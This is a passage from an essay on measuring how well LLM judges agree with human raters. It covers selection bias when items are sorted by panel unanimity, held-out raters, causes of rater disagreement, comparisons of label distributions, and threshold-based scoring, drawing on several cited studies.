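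A judge that behaves exactly like an ordinary person would score the same as the fresh rater. It would seem 21 points worse than the humans on unanimous items and 23 points better on split items, although it is no different from them on either. The items in the two groups are equally difficult, since sorting only separated the panels that happened to agree from those that didn't. So the pattern in the MNLI table alone doesn't show that a judge is worse than a person.

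New raters behave much like this in practice. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 sentence pairs on which only three of the five original raters had agreed. The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the Stanford pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. For example, three of the five original raters had decided that a woman wearing headphones on a bench was definitely listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new raters said they couldn't tell from the sentence.

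A judge that always gave the answer preferred by the 100 new raters would therefore match the old majority on only 68% of those MNLI pairs. Elangovan and colleagues selected their most contested group in nearly the same way, so Sonnet's 61% on that group is closer to the best possible score than it appears.

Unanimous panels are more reliable but not perfect. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 Stanford pairs on which all five original raters had agreed. The new labels had an average entropy of 0.31, where 0 would mean complete agreement. That implies between 5% and 10% of people dissenting if the share was the same on every pair, and somewhat more if it varied. A new rater might therefore match a unanimous panel about nine times in ten. Sonnet matched 80% of the unanimous Stanford panels, so its shortfall against a new human rater was probably closer to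 10 points than 20.

### Sorting with some raters and scoring with others

The remedy is to use different raters for grouping items and for measuring agreement. With five raters per item, three can decide which group an item belongs to, leaving two to measure agreement. Human-human agreement is then the agreement between those two, and judge-human agreement is the judge's average agreement with each of them. Repeating this for all ten ways of choosing the three and averaging the results uses every label. In the 80% example, the two remaining raters agree 68% of the time in both groups, and a judge that behaves like them agrees with them at the same rate.

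This takes at least four raters, two to sort and two to score. Small sorting panels also put many items in the wrong group, which makes the groups look more alike than they are.

Elangovan and colleagues include a comparison with "another human annotator", but this person appears to come from the same panel. In their tables for summaries and MT-Bench, each judge's score against this person is the same as its score against the majority on every unanimous group. The scores must match if this person was one of the raters who agreed, but such a match would be very unlikely if the person came from outside the panel.

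Their best evidence comes from a dataset in which between 100 and 150 people judged whether each of 350 chatbot conversations was safe. No single vote has much effect on a majority that large, so comparing a panel member with the majority is nearly as good as comparing someone who didn't vote. On the conversations where at least 80% of people agreed, the average rater matched the majority 86% of the time and Llama-3-70B matched it 34% of the time, a gap of 52 points. On the most contested conversations, the figures were 53% and 43%, a gap of 10 points. This judge did badly throughout, so the result doesn't show how a good one would behave, but it confirms that a judge can be far worse than people on clear items and still look close to them on contested ones.

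Unanimous items are also worth reading individually. All five people said that "Three women in dress suits walk by a building" implies that three women are travelling by foot, but Llama 3.1 8B classified it as not implying this every time. Ambiguity doesn't explain that error, and an average wouldn't reveal it.

### More recent judges

The judges in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the models in use at the end of 2026. The closest recent counterpart, though not a replication, is *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), which examines what chatbots do when a user disputes an answer. Its judge, Llama 3.3 70B, decided whether the chatbot had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a human expert, and 0.54 between two experts.

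The two experts gave the same label to 69 of the 100 responses they both read. The judge matched 44.9% of those 69 shared labels. If the experts were typical, a third expert should match at least 69% of such labels on average, because a label that two people share is easier to match than one person's label. This gap suggests that the difficulty of the four-way distinction does not fully explain the judge's errors, although Alnasser and colleagues took the similar kappas as a sign that the distinction is hard for everyone. The judge mostly confused degrees of revision, and reached 85.2% agreement when the researchers asked only whether the chatbot had kept or dropped its claim.

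The 44.9% is hard to reconcile with the judge's 70.9% agreement with the first expert on the full sample of 320 responses. Even if the judge had sided with that expert in every dispute, it could have matched them on at most 62 of the 100 shared responses. Either the shared responses were unusually hard for the judge or one of the figures is wrong.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from averages alone. Its judge had a kappa of 0.405 to 0.469 with people on a yes-or-no decision, and two people had a kappa of 0.395 with each other on the same 30 items. The paper infers that the main source of error is ambiguity in the labels rather than a systematic failure of the judge. That may be true, but similar averages can't establish it. A better test would be to count the items on which the two people agreed with each other but the judge disagreed with them.

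*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) samples mistakes by an automated judge called Jev, many of which language models repeated. On six datasets with several raters per item, only 10 of 72 sampled errors fell on items where the raters were unanimous. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations rated by physicians, 11 of the 12 sampled errors did. These counts show that label ambiguity can account for most of a judge's apparent errors on one dataset and almost none on another. They don't show that Jev was more accurate on one kind of item, because they aren't error rates.

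### What a split vote can mean

A rater may dissent by mistake, for example by clicking the wrong button. The guidelines may be unclear, for instance about whether sarcasm counts as an insult, or the text may have two defensible readings. More careful raters would make fewer mistakes, and better guidelines would settle unclear cases, but neither would remove a real difference of opinion.

Say, for example, that three people are labelling insults between friends as toxic or not toxic. Two of them think an insult is toxic whatever the relationship, and always say "toxic". The third thinks a joke both friends enjoy harms nobody, and always says "not toxic". Human-human agreement is 33% and the ceiling on judge-human agreement is 67%. The ceiling is below 100% because the raters hold different views, not because any of them made a mistake, and all three would give the same labels next week.

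A judge that perfectly applied the third person's principle would score 33%, and one that perfectly applied the two strict raters' principle would score 67%. If the researchers replaced one of the strict raters with someone who shared the third person's view, the scores would swap. The votes alone hint at a cause other than carelessness, since three raters choosing independently between two labels would split on at most 75% of items on average. A record of who cast each vote makes this clear, because the same person always dissents.

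*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, groups the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the raters, and separates systematic variation from random variation. Real datasets contain both kinds of variation, and researchers disagree about the proportions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, argue that most disagreement is legitimate. They looked for the causes of disputed votes in two large collections of human preferences between chatbot answers. An item could have several causes. Length was a factor in 38% of disputes in one collection and 44% in the other, and an underspecified request in 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or taken less seriously, were a factor in 14% and 24%. They also found that model judges consistently picked a winner even when people were divided, and so penalised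 chatbots that asked the user to clarify a vague request.

However, Zhang and colleagues inferred these causes from reading the answers, without asking the raters. When three of them independently classified the same disputes, their kappa was just under 0.6. They also left out items on which the raters had only slight preferences, where random variation is probably most common.

*JudgeProfile* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Pairs of raters agreed on which answer was better overall in 246 of 396 comparisons (62%), but they agreed on which was better in a particular respect in 1,003 of 1,087 (92%). This suggests that raters saw the same strengths and weaknesses but weighed them differently. Because 21 of the 23 cases were disputes, the figures can show how people disagree but not how often they do in general.

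In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 raters judge the same chatbot answers twice, once by scoring each answer and once by choosing between two. Raters' preferences in one format agreed with their own preferences in the other at a weighted kappa of 0.50, while different raters using the same format agreed at about 0.40. If firm personal views caused most of the disagreement, raters should have agreed with themselves much more than with each other, unless the change of format altered what they were judging.

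The two formats mostly caused strong disagreement on different items, with an overlap of 0.25. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item. The selection effect described above could also explain some of this, because only two people labelled each item and many pairs will have disagreed by chance. When the researchers added the scoring task's labels to the choosing task's, alpha fell from 0.72 to 0.55 on the items that had seemed clear and rose from −0.69 to −0.11 on those that had seemed ambiguous. Alpha hardly changed over all the items.

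### Comparing the spread of labels

If a split vote reflects two defensible views, a judge that reports only the majority view omits the other. Researchers can compare the distribution of the judge's labels with the distribution of human labels. Elangovan and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less.

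Three votes are too few to estimate the spread of opinion on one item, so they first group the items by the most common human label, or by the median for ratings. Within each group, they pool all the human labels and all the judge's labels and compare the two distributions. The final score is the average over the groups, weighted by size. (Their formula and their published code differ, since the code takes a square root, so readers should check which version a paper uses.)

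Pooling hides which items the judge got wrong. Suppose a group has ten items whose majority label is A, seven of them unanimous and three split 2–1. The 30 human labels are 90% A. A judge that says B once and A nine times gets a perfect score of 0, whether its B falls on a split item or contradicts a unanimous panel. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend reporting the sorted agreement scores as well.

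The two kinds of measure can rank judges differently. On 38 comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, GPT-4 as a judge matched the human majority 61% of the time and Sonnet 50%, but Sonnet's spread of labels was closer to the humans' (a distance of 0.13, against 0.18 for GPT-4).

Asking a judge the same question many times doesn't necessarily produce a human-like spread either. On the most contested MNLI items, alpha was 0.04 between people but 0.93 between Sonnet's repeated answers. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared the probabilities that seven newer reasoning models assigned to each answer with the 100 labels per item collected by Nie and colleagues. Reasoning usually brought the spread closer to the human one, even when it made the top answer less accurate. One Qwen model's accuracy on the MNLI items fell from 69% to 64%,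 while its divergence from the human labels fell from 0.093 to 0.080. When Chen and colleagues gave one model's reasoning to another, the reasoning almost entirely determined which answer ranked first, but the spread depended mainly on the model that received it. Predicting the majority and predicting the range of opinion therefore seem to be separate abilities.

### When one rater would accept both labels

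Guerdan and colleagues argue that even the full spread of votes can mislead, because a form that allows only one label hides which raters would have accepted either. Suppose 50% of people consider a comment toxic, 20% consider it not toxic, and 30% find both labels reasonable. If that last group chooses at random, the vote is 65% to 35%. The vote would be the same if 65% were sure the comment was toxic and 35% were sure it wasn't. In the first case, 80% would accept the label "toxic", compared with 65% in the second.

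They prove that nobody can recover the first kind of information from single-label votes unless the instructions say what to do when several labels fit. They prefer writing such instructions, for example by adding a "maybe" option with a clear definition. Otherwise, they recommend asking raters to mark every label they find reasonable. The judge does the same, and its score is the squared difference between the share of people who accept each label and the judge's rate of accepting it.

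In tests with eight models on 11 tasks, the choice of method could change which judge looked best. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first by ordinary agreement and Mistral Small came seventh. By the new method, Mistral Small came first, and Sonnet was 30% worse at reproducing human decisions about which comments to filter.

These tests used only ordinary single-label votes, though, and Guerdan and colleagues assumed various rates at which people who chose one label would also have accepted the other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, an established measure of the difference between distributions, did almost as well as their own measure until that rate reached about 20% to 30%. The advantage of their measure therefore depends on how often real raters would accept both labels, which probably varies a lot between tasks.

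### When a decision needs one label

A moderator has to remove a comment or leave it up, and a benchmark has to pass or fail an answer. For these decisions, getting the majority label right can matter more than closely matching the spread of opinion. If 55% of people call a comment toxic and a judge estimates 45%, the two distributions are close, but a majority rule gives opposite decisions. A judge that estimates 100% misrepresents the spread of opinion but still gives the majority's decision.

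A majority is only one possible threshold, and Guerdan and colleagues suggest that the person who uses the labels should set it. A service for children might remove anything that 30% of people would call toxic, while a political forum might require 70%. Researchers can then score the judge on whether it places each item on the same side of the threshold as the human raters do. With only three raters per item, the possible shares are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, so one person's vote decides whether many comments meet either threshold.
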